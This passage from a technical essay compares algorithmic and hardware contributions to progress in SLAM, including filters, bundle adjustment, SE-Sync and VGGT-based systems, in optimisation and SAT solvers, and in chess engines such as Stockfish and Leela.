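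Adding points improved accuracy greatly, while adding images hardly helped. Bundle adjustment's running time grows linearly with the number of points, but the filter's grows with the cube. The growth is cubic rather than quadratic because the camera sees all the points at once, so the program has to invert a matrix that covers all of them. Adding points was therefore the most efficient way to gain accuracy, but it is where filters scale worst. Strasdat and colleagues measured accuracy in bits, a logarithmic measure of how much the uncertainty shrinks. The filter took less computation only for improvements of less than about 3 bits over the least accurate setting, which used a single image and 12 points.

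They concluded that keyframes gave the most accuracy per unit of computing time in most modern applications, but that filtering might still be useful in systems with little processing power. They suggested that the first real-time single-camera system, which Davison had demonstrated seven years earlier, may have been such a case, though they had not analysed absolute processing levels.

Suppose each method can handle 30 points in the time available. If computing time follows these growth rates exactly, a machine 100 times faster raises the filter's limit to about 140 points and bundle adjustment's to 3,000. Faster hardware therefore helps bundle adjustment far more. The better formulation depended on the hardware, so a roboticist could have been right to choose the filter in 2003 and keyframes in 2010.

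*Visual SLAM* (Strasdat, Montiel and Davison, 2012), a longer study, dropped the assumption of equal accuracy. It built complete versions of both systems, for one camera and for a stereo pair, and ran 500 random trials for each setting in four scenes. In three of the scenes the filter was nearly as accurate as bundle adjustment. In the fourth, a sharp 90-degree turn, the filter with one camera was much less accurate. The paper concluded that keyframes were better in all the scenarios. Its abstract no longer mentions a niche for filters, although the measurements still show that the filter is efficient only at low accuracy. The comparison covers short movements and assumes that the program always matches points between images correctly.

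Klein and Murray's 2007 keyframe system also shows how a formulation can suit a particular kind of chip. They realised that bundle adjustment does not have to run at the camera's frame rate. On a multi-core processor, one thread tracked the camera in every image against the existing map, while another improved the map as often as it could. The work is harder to split in a standard filter, where each new image updates the pose and the whole map together.

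### Proving that an answer is the best one

Repeated linearisation only reduces the error from the initial guess. Because rotations make the sum of squares non-convex, the program can stop at a local minimum far from the global one. Rosen, Doherty and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in Inference and Representation for Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, show a robot's route through a multilevel parking garage for which such a search produced useless maps. The search also gave no warning, because reaching a local minimum does not reveal whether a lower one exists. No efficient algorithm can find the best answer in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

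Certifiable methods solve the cases that robots usually encounter and prove that each answer is the best possible. They began with pose graphs, in which the only unknowns are poses and each measurement relates two of them. Carlone and colleagues developed a check for whether a candidate answer was the best possible. The check used semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices in which every local minimum is a global minimum. General-purpose solvers could handle only a few hundred poses, however, and the candidate still had to come from a local search.

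SE-Sync finds the answer as well as checking it. In *A Certifiably Correct Algorithm for Synchronization over the Special Euclidean Group*, Rosen, Carlone and colleagues (2016) use the fact that a formula gives the best positions once the rotations are known. They place all n rotation matrices side by side in one matrix M, and the sum of squares then depends only on Z = MᵀM. Any Z that comes from rotations is positive semidefinite, the matrix equivalent of being nonnegative, and has 3-by-3 identity matrices along its diagonal. SE-Sync searches over all matrices with these two properties, including those that don't come from rotations.

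Every local minimum of this larger search is a global minimum, and it cannot be higher than the minimum of the original problem. The program extracts rotations from the result and calculates their sum of squares. If that sum equals the minimum of the larger search, the equality certifies that no other set of rotations can do better. Rosen and colleagues proved that this works whenever the noise is below some threshold.

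To make the search fast, they used a technique by Burer and Monteiro that replaces Z with YᵀY, where Y has only a few rows. With 8,000 poses, Z has 576 million entries, while a five-row Y has 120,000. The substitution can bring back false valleys, but a theorem by Boumal and colleagues provides a test for whether the program has reached the true minimum. If Y fails the test, the program adds a row and continues.

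Starting from random guesses, SE-Sync found the best solution and certified it as optimal on six standard datasets of 1,661 to 8,000 poses, in 3.6 to 203 seconds. Gauss–Newton, the ordinary downhill method, did badly on some of them when it started from the wheel readings, and on the largest dataset it stopped at a sum of squares 6.5 times the minimum. When it started from a good modern initialisation, it came within about 0.02% of the minimum on all six. On these datasets, SE-Sync's main advantages were a proof of optimality and not needing a good initial guess.

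In this first paper, Rosen and colleagues said the method needed an amount of computation comparable to that of Gauss–Newton. In the extended version, *SE-Sync* (2016), Rosen, Carlone and colleagues reported that it was more than ten times faster than Gauss–Newton, with both methods written in MATLAB and run on one laptop with a 2.80 GHz Xeon processor. This makes the comparison fair to the methods, but it is weaker evidence of how SE-Sync would perform against the heavily tuned libraries that roboticists use. In simulations, the certificate held for typical rotation errors of up to about 15 degrees, roughly ten times the error of ordinary sensors. With more noise the method failed, while Gauss–Newton with a good initialisation still did remarkably well, though nobody could certify its answers.

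Rosen and colleagues wrote in the 2021 review that by 2016 researchers considered SLAM relatively well understood for mapping simple geometric features with well-characterised sensors. They cite a 2016 survey by Cadena and colleagues, which also covered robustness, larger scale and richer maps. Problems still open in 2021 included operating over long periods and building maps that represent objects as well as points. Certifiable methods worked mainly offline, on complete recordings, and each large-scale method needed a purpose-built optimiser.

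### Old mathematics on newer machines

In most of these comparisons, the methods ran on the same machine, so faster chips cannot explain the differences. In those comparisons, skipping zeros gave the largest speedup, cutting the time on the eight-camera problem from 37 minutes to 0.7 seconds, a factor of about 3,000. On the Manhattan test, updating the solution instead of recomputing it gave a speedup of 6.5 times, while a newer laptop and new code together gave 22 times.

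However, the factor of 3,000 is measured against a weak baseline, because specialists outside robotics had long since stopped solving such problems densely. Surveyors and photogrammetrists, who make maps from photographs, had been estimating camera positions and ground points together for decades, and they named the method bundle adjustment. Duane Brown reviewed its progress and prospects in 1976. In 1980 Golub and Plemmons published a method for large surveying problems that relied on a good ordering of the unknowns. Square-root methods also predate Square Root SAM. Engineers developed the square-root information filter in 1969 for the Mariner 10 mission to Venus, and by 1979 a standard textbook reported the view that square-root filters should always replace the ordinary kind. Eliminating variables goes back to Gauss in the early 1800s.

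Much of the progress therefore consisted of recognising that SLAM had a structure other fields already knew how to exploit. The new formulation was a huge advance over what roboticists had been using, but a much smaller one over the best method known in any field in 1980, to which it added mainly better orderings, incremental updates and, later, certificates. Strasdat and colleagues attribute the delay to the different aims of the two communities. Vision researchers reconstructed scenes from small sets of images and could wait for the answer, whereas roboticists needed an answer while the robot was moving. The two communities saw that they were working on the same problem only once they shared a probabilistic language.

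Hardware may explain part of the delay too. In Dellaert and Kaess's simulation, the filter was faster than smoothing below about 600 landmarks, and in practice the full filter of the 1990s handled no more than a few hundred. Smoothing at every step might therefore have been slower on the maps of the time. The 600-landmark figure comes from one MATLAB experiment that refactorised the whole matrix each time, so a better smoother would have overtaken the filter on smaller maps. Even so, the sparse formulation has only a small advantage on small maps, and large maps became practical only with faster computers.

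Cameras also enlarged the problem. Using the laser scanner in Victoria Park, iSAM mapped 140 trees over 4 km. Using the eight cameras in the office building, Square Root SAM mapped 4,383 points over 190 m. Bundle adjustment suits problems with so many points better than filtering does, so better sensors made it more useful.

None of these studies measured what share of the progress in real-time systems came from hardware. Strasdat and colleagues credit both processing power and algorithms. Ordinary processors have been enough for the least-squares part, and by 2021 standard libraries could handle tens to hundreds of thousands of unknown states in real time on a single processor. Graphics processors (GPUs) mattered more for dense maps, which describe whole surfaces instead of scattered points. KinectFusion, an early system of this kind, paired a cheap depth camera with a GPU, which could process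 all the pixels of an image in parallel.

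## SLAM with large trained networks

The programs described so far work out a map by solving equations that relate poses, landmarks and readings. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford and Meta released a neural network that beat such programs on several tests without solving any equations at run time. VGGT (Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer) takes photographs of a scene and outputs the camera poses and the scene's shape in one pass. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue in *VGGT* (2025) that 3D reconstruction needs only a large standard network and plenty of labelled data, not a specially designed network. If so, the favourite example of people who credit formulation may instead support the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods win in the long run because they make use of growing compute.

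### What VGGT computes

The input is anything from one image to several hundred, in any order, with no information about the camera or where it stood. For each image, the network outputs:

- nine numbers for the camera: four for its rotation, three for its position and two for its field of view;
- a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface at every pixel;
- a point map, which gives the 3D position of every pixel in the coordinates of the first camera;
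- a grid of features that a second, smaller network uses to follow points from image to image.

The unknowns are therefore the same as in bundle adjustment, with a landmark for every pixel. VGGT differs in how it estimates them from the images.

A pretrained image network called DINO cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. VGGT adds a token for the camera and a few spare ones. The tokens then pass through layers of attention, in which each token collects information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. VGGT alternates 24 layers in which tokens draw only on their own image with 24 global layers, in which they draw on every image. Wang and colleagues call the design "fairly standard" apart from this alternation. Alternating the layers reduced the error in the reconstructed points on the ETH3D dataset to 0.709, from 0.827 for a network of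 the same size with only global layers.

The choice of outputs matters about as much, and it is still a human decision about how to formulate the problem. Depth and camera together determine the point map through a simple formula, so some outputs are redundant. Yet when Wang and colleagues left the camera out of the training objective, the point error rose from 0.709 to 0.834.

VGGT has about 1.2 billion parameters. According to the preprint *VGGT* (2025), training took nine days on 64 A100 GPUs, or about 13,800 GPU-hours, and used 17 collections of real and synthetic scenes. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion low-precision operations a second, so the run used at most about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. The 18-core machine in Leiserson's lecture would have needed up to 1,400 years to perform that many operations. Researchers could not have trained such a network on the processors that were enough for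 sparse least squares.

### Accuracy with and without bundle adjustment

Wang and colleagues compared VGGT with other methods on ten random images per scene. For every pair of images, they measured the angular errors in the relative camera rotation and the direction of movement. The score is the percentage of pairs with errors below a threshold, averaged over all thresholds up to 30 degrees, so 100 is perfect. None of the methods had been trained on the RealEstate10K scenes, and all ran on one H100 GPU.

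| Method | RealEstate10K | CO3Dv2 | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP, the standard classical pipeline, with learned matching | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15 s |
| MASt3R, a network for image pairs, plus optimisation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 9 s |
| VGGSfM v2, a network with bundle adjustment | 78.9 | 83.4 | 10 s |
| VGGT alone | 85.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 s |
| VGGT, then bundle adjustment | 93.5 | 91.8 | 1.8 s |

VGGT alone was about 50 times faster than VGGSfM and more accurate. Adding bundle adjustment closed more than half of the gap between VGGT's score and 100 on RealEstate10K, and almost a third of it on CO3Dv2. Bundle adjustment took only 1.6 seconds because the network's output was already a good starting point. The main weakness of least squares is that it needs such a starting point, as the parking garage example showed.

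Ten random images are also hard for classical methods, which need plenty of overlap between views. With enough overlap, bundle adjustment can reduce angular errors to a few hundredths of a degree, but a score with thresholds up to 30 degrees barely reflects that precision.

### More data and larger models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *VGGT-Ω*, the successor to VGGT, whether reconstruction improves with scale, as language models do. They trained networks of 200 million to 10 billion parameters on 2,000 to 2 million image sequences, and measured the average distance between predicted and true 3D points on six datasets. Larger models had lower errors throughout. With a model of 1 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in data also lowered the error, from 0.275 with the least data to 0.073 with the most.

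All the models processed about the same number of tokens in training, so the gain from data came from more varied scenes and needed no extra compute. Better text similarly improved the small language models that Patel and Han trained. Wang and colleagues suggest that the curves may follow power laws. If so, halving the error takes about 37 times as much data. In the conference version, they conclude that more data would still improve the results.

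Three changes to the network made this training affordable:

1. Each image gets 16 extra tokens, called registers. In a quarter of the global layers, only the registers exchange information between images. This saves about 23% of the operations in the main part of the network and barely affects the error (0.073 against 0.071).
2. A small, simple layer replaces the high-resolution layers that produced the depth map, which had few parameters but took up a great deal of memory.
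3. The network outputs only cameras and depth. The point map and the matching of points between images survive as terms in the training objective, which need no output layers of their own. Without these terms, the error rises to 0.078.

Together the changes cut the memory needed for training by about 70%. Wang and colleagues used the freed memory to train on 15 times as much labelled data as VGGT had, with 128 H100 GPUs. The table shows a stricter score that counts only errors below 3 degrees. MegaSaM is an optimisation-based system for video with moving objects.

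| Test | MegaSaM | VGGT (1.2 billion parameters) | VGGT-Ω (1 billion) | VGGT-Ω (10 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Scenes | 10.6 | 10.9 | 27.4 | 36.4 |
| NRGBD | 17.2 | 81.7 | 90.1 | 92.5 |
| ETH3D | 5.9 | 18.8 | 51.5 | 56.3 |
| DyCheck | 26.8 | 21.0 | 35.9 | 43.7 |
| Sintel | 22.5 | 15.0 | 35.5 | 40.0 |
| TUM-Dynamic | 15.4 | 16.6 | 30.0 | 36.4 |

The average score over the six tests rose from 27 for VGGT to 45 for the smaller VGGT-Ω and 51 for the larger one. Three quarters of the gain came from more data, longer training and a better design, with no increase in model size. The rest came from making the model ten times larger. Enlarging the model first might have given a different split, but nobody has published that experiment. MegaSaM probably scored lower than it would have on continuous video, because it too received ten random images.

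Wang and colleagues gave up some accuracy for a simpler network that others could build on. The strict score would have been 4% to 6% higher if they had let the network refine its camera estimates repeatedly, as the original VGGT did, and fed the raw colours into the depth output.

### The cost of attention

Global attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of images. At VGGT's usual resolution, an image yields about 890 tokens, so a thousand images need nearly 800 billion comparisons in each global layer. The extended Kalman filter had a similar problem with landmarks, and a similar remedy may work here because most of the weights in VGGT's global attention are close to zero.

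*VGG-T³* (Elflein, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the quadratic growth in computation. In ordinary attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, and its output is an average of all the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. VGG-T³ instead trains a small network, while processing the scene, to predict the values from the keys, and then feeds the queries into that network. Because the network has a fixed size, computation grows only in proportion to the number of images.

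For 1,000 images, VGG-T³ took 58 seconds and VGGT took more than 11 minutes. For 2,000 images on four GPUs, VGG-T³ took 48.5 seconds and VGGT took about 26 minutes. On a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, VGG-T³ processed the 2,000 images in under four minutes, while VGGT ran out of memory.

The faster method is less accurate, mainly in the camera poses, which matter most for a robot. Its position error was twice VGGT's on one standard dataset and three times VGGT's on another. It also depended on training with the slower algorithm. Elflein and colleagues started from VGGT's trained weights and retrained the global layers, using about 12% of the original training compute. In a smaller experiment, a network that used the fast method from the start stopped improving at a much worse result. A later method, *BlazeVGGT* (2026), reports a 13-fold speedup at 2,000 images with no retraining.

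Part of the limit came from the implementation. VGGT's code stored intermediate results from all 24 pairs of layers, although the output layers needed results from only four. After Wang and colleagues corrected this, VGGT could process more than 1,000 images on one A100.

### Factor graphs around the network

A robot's camera produces thousands of images, but VGGT can process only about 60 at once on a 24 GB graphics card. VGGT-SLAM therefore splits the video into short stretches, runs VGGT on each to get a submap, and joins the submaps with a factor graph. Neighbouring submaps share one image.

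Submaps are difficult to join because the network is not given the camera's calibration, meaning its focal length and related properties. Without it, a submap may have a projective distortion, which keeps straight lines straight but changes angles and proportions. Fifteen numbers describe the mismatch between two submaps: three for position, three for rotation, one for scale, five for calibration and three for the remaining distortion. The first VGGT-SLAM estimated all fifteen at every join. Small errors accumulated and warped the map, and when the camera saw only a flat wall or floor, the points did not contain enough information to determine all fifteen.

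In *VGGT-SLAM 2.0*, Maggio and Carlone (2026) noticed that the image shared by two submaps must have the same position, rotation and calibration in both, because it is the same photograph. Their program enforces this and estimates only the scale, which removes the fifteen-number drift and the failures on flat surfaces. The factor graph also has a node for every image VGGT processes, instead of one for each submap as in the earlier version, so it can correct errors within submaps.

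The new version also finds more loop closures, the moments when the robot recognises a place it has already mapped. A separate network proposes an earlier image that looks similar. Maggio and Carlone found that layer 22 of VGGT shows strong attention between matching parts of two images, even on a plain white wall, and the program uses this to reject false matches. In an office full of similar cubicles, false matches had made the reconstruction fail. With the check, the program found four loop closures, and none were false.

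Without camera calibration, the average position error on nine indoor recordings from the TUM RGB-D benchmark was 4.1 cm, 23% less than the first version's 5.3 cm. Nobody retrained the network, so the whole gain came from reformulating how its outputs fit together and from better loop closure. For each submap, the factor graph took 8 milliseconds and VGGT took 1,248.

Systems given the camera's calibration, which the classical formulation requires the user to supply, are more accurate on the same recordings. For example, DROID-SLAM (Teed and Deng, 2021) alternates between a network that estimates how pixels move between images and layers that perform bundle adjustment. Its average error was 3.8 cm with calibration and 15.8 cm without.

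Other recordings are much less favourable to VGGT. *HyVGGT-VO* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 11 recordings from a small drone. With loop closure, DROID-SLAM's average error was 2 cm and VGGT-SLAM 2.0's was 103 cm. DROID-SLAM's results elsewhere in the study suggest that it was given the camera calibration, which probably accounts for part of the gap. ORB-SLAM3, a classical system with no neural network, had errors of 4 to 20 cm on ten of the drone recordings, where it was far more accurate than VGGT-SLAM 2.0 but less accurate than DROID-SLAM. It failed on the other drone recording and completed only three of the nine TUM recordings, while DROID-SLAM and VGGT-SLAM 2.0 completed every recording in both sets.

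### Whether the network learned the formulation

These results could be consistent with the case for formulation if VGGT rediscovered multi-view geometry during training. In classical theory, when two cameras see the same point, its position in one image and the cameras' relative pose restrict it to a particular line in the other image, a relation called epipolar geometry. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Data Priors in VGGT* (Bratulić, Mittal, Brox and Rupprecht, 2025) probed the network for matching points and for epipolar structure. The behaviour of layer 22 also fits this explanation, since finding matching points is the first step of a classical pipeline. But a probe can only show that a network contains some information. Researchers can test whether the network uses it to calculate poses by disrupting that information and checking whether the poses get worse.

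VGGT's outputs suggest that it learned the geometry only approximately. Points calculated from its depth maps and cameras have an error of 0.677 on ETH3D, while its own point maps have an error of 0.709. The two sets of points would be identical if the outputs exactly satisfied the formula that connects them. VGGT can also assign different calibrations to the same photograph in two submaps, which is why Maggio and Carlone had to force them to agree. Running bundle adjustment afterwards also helps more than it would if VGGT already minimised the same errors.

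The network also does things that the classical formulation cannot. It produces a plausible scene from two photographs that don't overlap and so have no matching points. From a picture of an oil painting it reconstructs the depth of the painted scene, although the canvas is flat. These answers depend on knowledge of what scenes usually look like, which helps with blank walls and blurred images but can mislead. Wang and colleagues found that VGGT-Ω sometimes treated people as part of the ground, an error it had learned from noisy training data.

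More accurately, the network learned a good approximation to the solution, along with regularities of ordinary scenes that the classical equations leave out.

### Where the training labels come from

VGGT learned from images with known camera poses and depths. These labels came from depth sensors, computer-generated scenes, and structure from motion, the classical process of matching points between photographs and running bundle adjustment.

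VGGT-Ω relies on classical geometry even more openly. Wang and colleagues began with about 40 million videos. An AI model that can read images rejected 90% of them as impossible to reconstruct or likely to give poor results. For the rest, a pipeline masked out objects that might move and matched points between frames. It then ran COLMAP, with the original VGGT providing an initial guess when too few matches agreed. Further steps calculated depth maps, checked them against each other and discarded doubtful sequences, which left about 800,000 videos, or 2%. Wang and colleagues wanted the precision of bundle adjustment because they found that a small set of very accurate labels was more useful than a larger, noisier one.

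These videos make up roughly a fifth of the 4 million labelled sequences. Most of the rest come from existing datasets, and Wang and colleagues recommend drawing about 80% of each round of training from synthetic scenes. Using synthetic scenes reduces the dependence on bundle adjustment but not on the SLAM formulation, because a renderer calculates what a camera at a known pose would see, which is SLAM's observation model run forwards.

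Labels may also limit further progress. If the power law held, halving the error once more would take about 74 million sequences. At a 2% yield, the pipeline would have to process 3.7 billion videos to supply them.

Learning from unlabelled video would avoid this, but so far it has helped little. Wang and colleagues trained VGGT-Ω on 18 million unlabelled videos by having one copy of the network match another copy's predictions on altered versions of the same images. Replacing a tenth of the training steps with this method reduced the error from 0.073 to 0.070, but it worked only on a network already trained on labelled data. Several other approaches failed. *MaskedVGGT* (2026) spends the first half of training on images alone, but the second half still uses camera and depth labels.

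### Robots and headsets

A robot or a headset must compute its pose many times a second on a computer with little memory and limited power. Large networks are poorly suited to these conditions. VGGT-SLAM 2.0 processed 3.5 images a second on a Jetson Thor, a computer that Nvidia makes for robots. DROID-SLAM ran out of memory on a laptop with an 8 GB graphics card.

Pang and colleagues therefore built a system that uses VGGT sparingly. A classical tracker follows small patches from one image to the next, and the system runs VGGT to recover tracking when more than a fifth of the points are lost. VGGT also supplies the dense map. When the system combines poses from the two sources, it assumes that VGGT's errors in movement, relative to distance, are five times as large as the tracker's. On the same laptop it produced 16 poses and about three map updates a second. It also completed four difficult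 recordings on which the classical tracker alone failed.

Measurements like these favour running classical tracking and sparse least squares continuously on small devices in 2026, with a network for recovery and dense maps. The tests covered only research systems, so manufacturers may have chosen something else. The case for networks would be stronger if they needed much less computation. Wang and colleagues suggest that a version of VGGT-Ω in which only registers exchange information between images might suit such devices. It needs 6% of the operations and processes 1,000 images in 11.7 seconds instead of 240 on an A100, but it is only about as accurate as the original VGGT.

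## Optimisation solvers and chess programs: old software on new machines

Most of the SLAM comparisons ran several methods on one computer, so the contribution of hardware could only be guessed. For optimisation solvers and chess programs, researchers can measure the contributions of both software and hardware, because working copies of twenty-year-old programs survive and the problems have not changed. They can run an old program on a new computer and, with more difficulty, a new program on an old one.

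### Linear and integer programming

A linear program is a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Suppose a workshop earns $500 on a table and $400 on a bench. A table takes 6 hours and 1 sheet of plywood, a bench takes 4 hours and 2 sheets, and the workshop has 24 hours and 6 sheets. With x tables and y benches, the limits are 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6. The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 benches, for $2,100. In a mixed-integer program, some or all of the unknowns must be whole numbers. If both x and y must be whole, the best plan is 4 tables and no benches, for $2,000. Rounding the first plan down to 1 bench earns only $1,900, and rounding it up to 2 exceeds both limits.

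Solvers find whole-number answers by branch and bound. They solve the linear program, split it into two cases (in the workshop problem, at most one bench or at least two), solve each, and split again where fractions remain. They drop any case that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far. The workshop problem takes five linear programs, called nodes, but large problems can take millions.

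A solver can often avoid the splitting by adding a limit called a cutting plane. Adding an eighth of the first limit to a quarter of the second gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, x + y can be at most 4. With that limit added, the solution to the linear program is four tables and no benches, so the solver needs only one node.

### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared the best commercial solvers of about 2001 with the best of 2020. They used the fastest old solver and the fastest new one for each problem, because which solver was fastest varied greatly from problem to problem.

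One test of hardware progress ran an old solver, CPLEX 7, on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Core i7. Over 33 linear programs, the newer machine was 21 times faster on average, with a range from 16 to 47. A second test, on network problems, showed a 20-fold speedup, which halved when other work kept the processor's remaining cores busy.

Running the old and new solvers on the same modern machine isolates the speedup from software. On problems that both generations finished within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs. Combined with a 20-fold speedup from hardware, this gives total speedups of about 180 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 42% of the total speedup for linear programs and 57% for mixed-integer programs.

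The results behind these averages vary very widely. The table compares old solvers on the Pentium III with new solvers on the Core i7 for four mixed-integer problems.

| Problem | Nodes, old | Nodes, new | Time, old | Time, new | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 131 | 24 | 54 s | 1.62 s | 33 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 440 s | 2.11 s | 209 |
| bell5 | 687,056 | 915 | 411 s | 0.03 s | 13,700 |
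| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 116,745 s | 2.67 s | 43,725 |

The largest speedups came from cutting the number of nodes. On the last problem, a solver that had needed 32 hours finished in under three seconds without splitting.

The factor of 50 also leaves out the problems that only new software can solve. MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection, has 240 problems, including 149 that no old solver could solve within 24 hours on the modern machine. On those 149, the new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds and finished 123 in less than ten minutes. Koch and colleagues chose not to convert this into a speedup, because the result would depend on how long they let the old solvers run. If they had counted each failure as taking the full time limit, the average speedup on MIPLIB 2017 would have been 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as 100 times the 24-hour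 limit would have raised it to 8,125.

Faster hardware would have helped the old solvers little with these problems. Only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours, so a machine 12 times faster would have added only 14 to the number they could solve in two hours. However, the old solvers could solve every linear program in the test that the new ones could, given enough time and memory, and Koch and colleagues found that theory had advanced little. The main change was the move to 64-bit computers, which can use more than 4 gigabytes of memory. One linear program with 29 million unknowns took 139 days to solve in 2009 and later 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores and 2 terabytes of memory.

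The two factors do not fully separate hardware gains from software gains. The newest solvers do not run on the old 32-bit computers, so Koch and colleagues never measured new software on an old machine. On the modern machine, the new solvers could use eight cores while the old ones mostly used one, so some of the factor of 50 credited to software depended on new hardware. The test problems also favoured new solvers, because Koch and colleagues left out problems that the new solvers could not finish in six hours, and developers had tuned their programs on the MIPLIB collections.

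Extra cores let a solver process many nodes at once, but this helps less when better algorithms leave fewer nodes to process. The old solvers solved two of the 339 mixed-integer problems in a single node, and the new ones solved 25. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithms no longer reinforce each other as they once did. In 2020, they knew of no leading solver that used GPUs, which suit dense matrices better than the sparse ones in these problems. That has begun to change for linear programs, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

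Estimates from other periods vary widely. Koch and colleagues cite work by Robert Bixby, a developer of CPLEX, who found that machines and algorithms each made solving linear programs about a thousand times faster between 1987 and 2001. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, which compounds to roughly 700,000-fold. Andrea Lodi measured a 68-fold gain between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX. The 1991 version solved 15% of the problems within the time limit and the 2007 version solved 67%, so differences in how unsolved problems were counted probably explain much of the disagreement.

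### A time-leap test for logic problems

The combination missing from Koch and colleagues' study has been tested on another problem, Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT solver looks for a way to set variables to true or false that makes a logical formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old and three new solvers on a 1999 Pentium III and on a 2019 server, giving each solver 200 problems and 15 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems the best solver of each generation solved.

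| | Best old solver (1996–2003) | Best new solver (2016–2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 73 | 106 |
| 2019 computer | 93 | 195 |

New hardware alone increased the number of problems solved by 20, new software alone by 33, and both together by 122. More than half of the gain required both. Following Shapley's rule, averaging over the two orders in which hardware and software could be upgraded gives software 55% of the credit. A single program can gain much less from new hardware. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one.

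Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems might give a different result. They rejected one collection because modern solvers found it too easy, and recent competition problems because they would not fit on the old computer. They also had trouble finding working programs. The source code of one old solver, siege, seems to be lost, and another old program would not run on a modern operating system.

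### Chess engines across the decades

Chess engines look ahead through a tree of possible moves and score the positions they reach. They assume each side will choose its best reply, and a method called alpha-beta search lets them skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice. A faster computer can search deeper in the same time. Elo ratings put engines on a common scale of strength, where a player rated 200 above an opponent should score about 76% of the points.

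The simplest test, running an old engine on a new machine, can fail if the opposing engine is too much stronger. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a match between Rebel 6 and a then-current version of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine. Rebel engines had been among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s, but Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, so the result doesn't show how much stronger Stockfish was.

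The next comparison was between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor from 2021 ran the engine about eight times as fast as one from 2013, but Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. The eightfold increase in speed added 189 Elo points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a list that ranks many engines, and 631 in Stockfish's own tests against itself, which exaggerate differences.

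From these figures the author concluded that compute explained 30% to 50% of the progress. That seems too high, because both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware and so measure only software. The total gain should also include the 189 points from the faster processor. If the gains add, hardware's share is 23% to 33%. Measured in doublings of compute, hardware's share is three out of eight, or 38%. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less.

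Other tests estimate how new software would perform on old machines by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, released in 2016, may examine. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost to IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an earlier post by the same author, estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's rating on an ordinary PC of 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* corrected the date to 1997, using speeds recorded for Stockfish on real machines. Engines of the time did not reach that level on a PC until about 2006, so the better software made up for roughly ten years of hardware progress.

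The corrected post also shows steeply diminishing returns to compute. An eightfold cut in compute lowered the rating by 62 points when starting from 17.5 million positions a move, but by 813 points when starting from 34,000. Hardware would therefore account for most of the early progress and little of the recent progress, even if chips had improved at a constant rate.

A match between a phone and a PC supports the same conclusion, though the evidence is weak. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) describes a new engine on a phone playing a 2006 engine on a desktop PC about 50 times faster. The phone won 5–1. Silver stopped after six games because he had to enter every move by hand, and the company that published the article sells Komodo.

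### A small network inside Stockfish

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that experts wrote and tuned by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small neural network as an alternative. Developers had trained it on millions of positions, each labelled with the score from a moderately deep search, so the network learned to predict in one step roughly what a search would find. Most moves change only a few of its inputs, and the engine recalculates only the parts they affect, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

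Stockfish kept its classical search when it added the neural network. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network halved the number of positions the engine examined per second. The network still raised the engine's rating by about 90 points in the developers' tests.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, uses a much larger network than Stockfish, runs it on GPUs, and examines far fewer positions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) measured how many positions Stockfish needed to play as well as Leela did with 400. Stockfish needed about 81,000 with its network and about 4.1 million with the handwritten formula, so the network cut the number of positions 50-fold at that level of play. If the network took twice as long as the formula to score each position, the compute-equivalent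 gain was about 25-fold.

Comparing how well Leela and Stockfish use compute is harder, because each runs badly on the other's hardware. *Chess AI* (2021) describes the usual workaround, a rough conversion rate between CPUs and GPUs. At a 2021 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), Stockfish examined about 150 million positions a second and Leela about 140,000. If that ratio of about a thousand to one represents equal computing power, the paper's experiments gave Leela 34 times as much as Stockfish.

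The hybrid design has won consistently on the tournament's hardware. Stockfish won its twelfth consecutive season in 2026, and Leela was the runner-up in ten of the twelve, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish's developers have removed the handwritten formula, which by then made up about a quarter of the code and added only about 2 Elo points, according to NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*.

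Stockfish owes a good deal of its success to Leela. Its developers trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored. A classical search program thus learned from a large network, the reverse of VGGT, which learned from the output of classical bundle adjustment.

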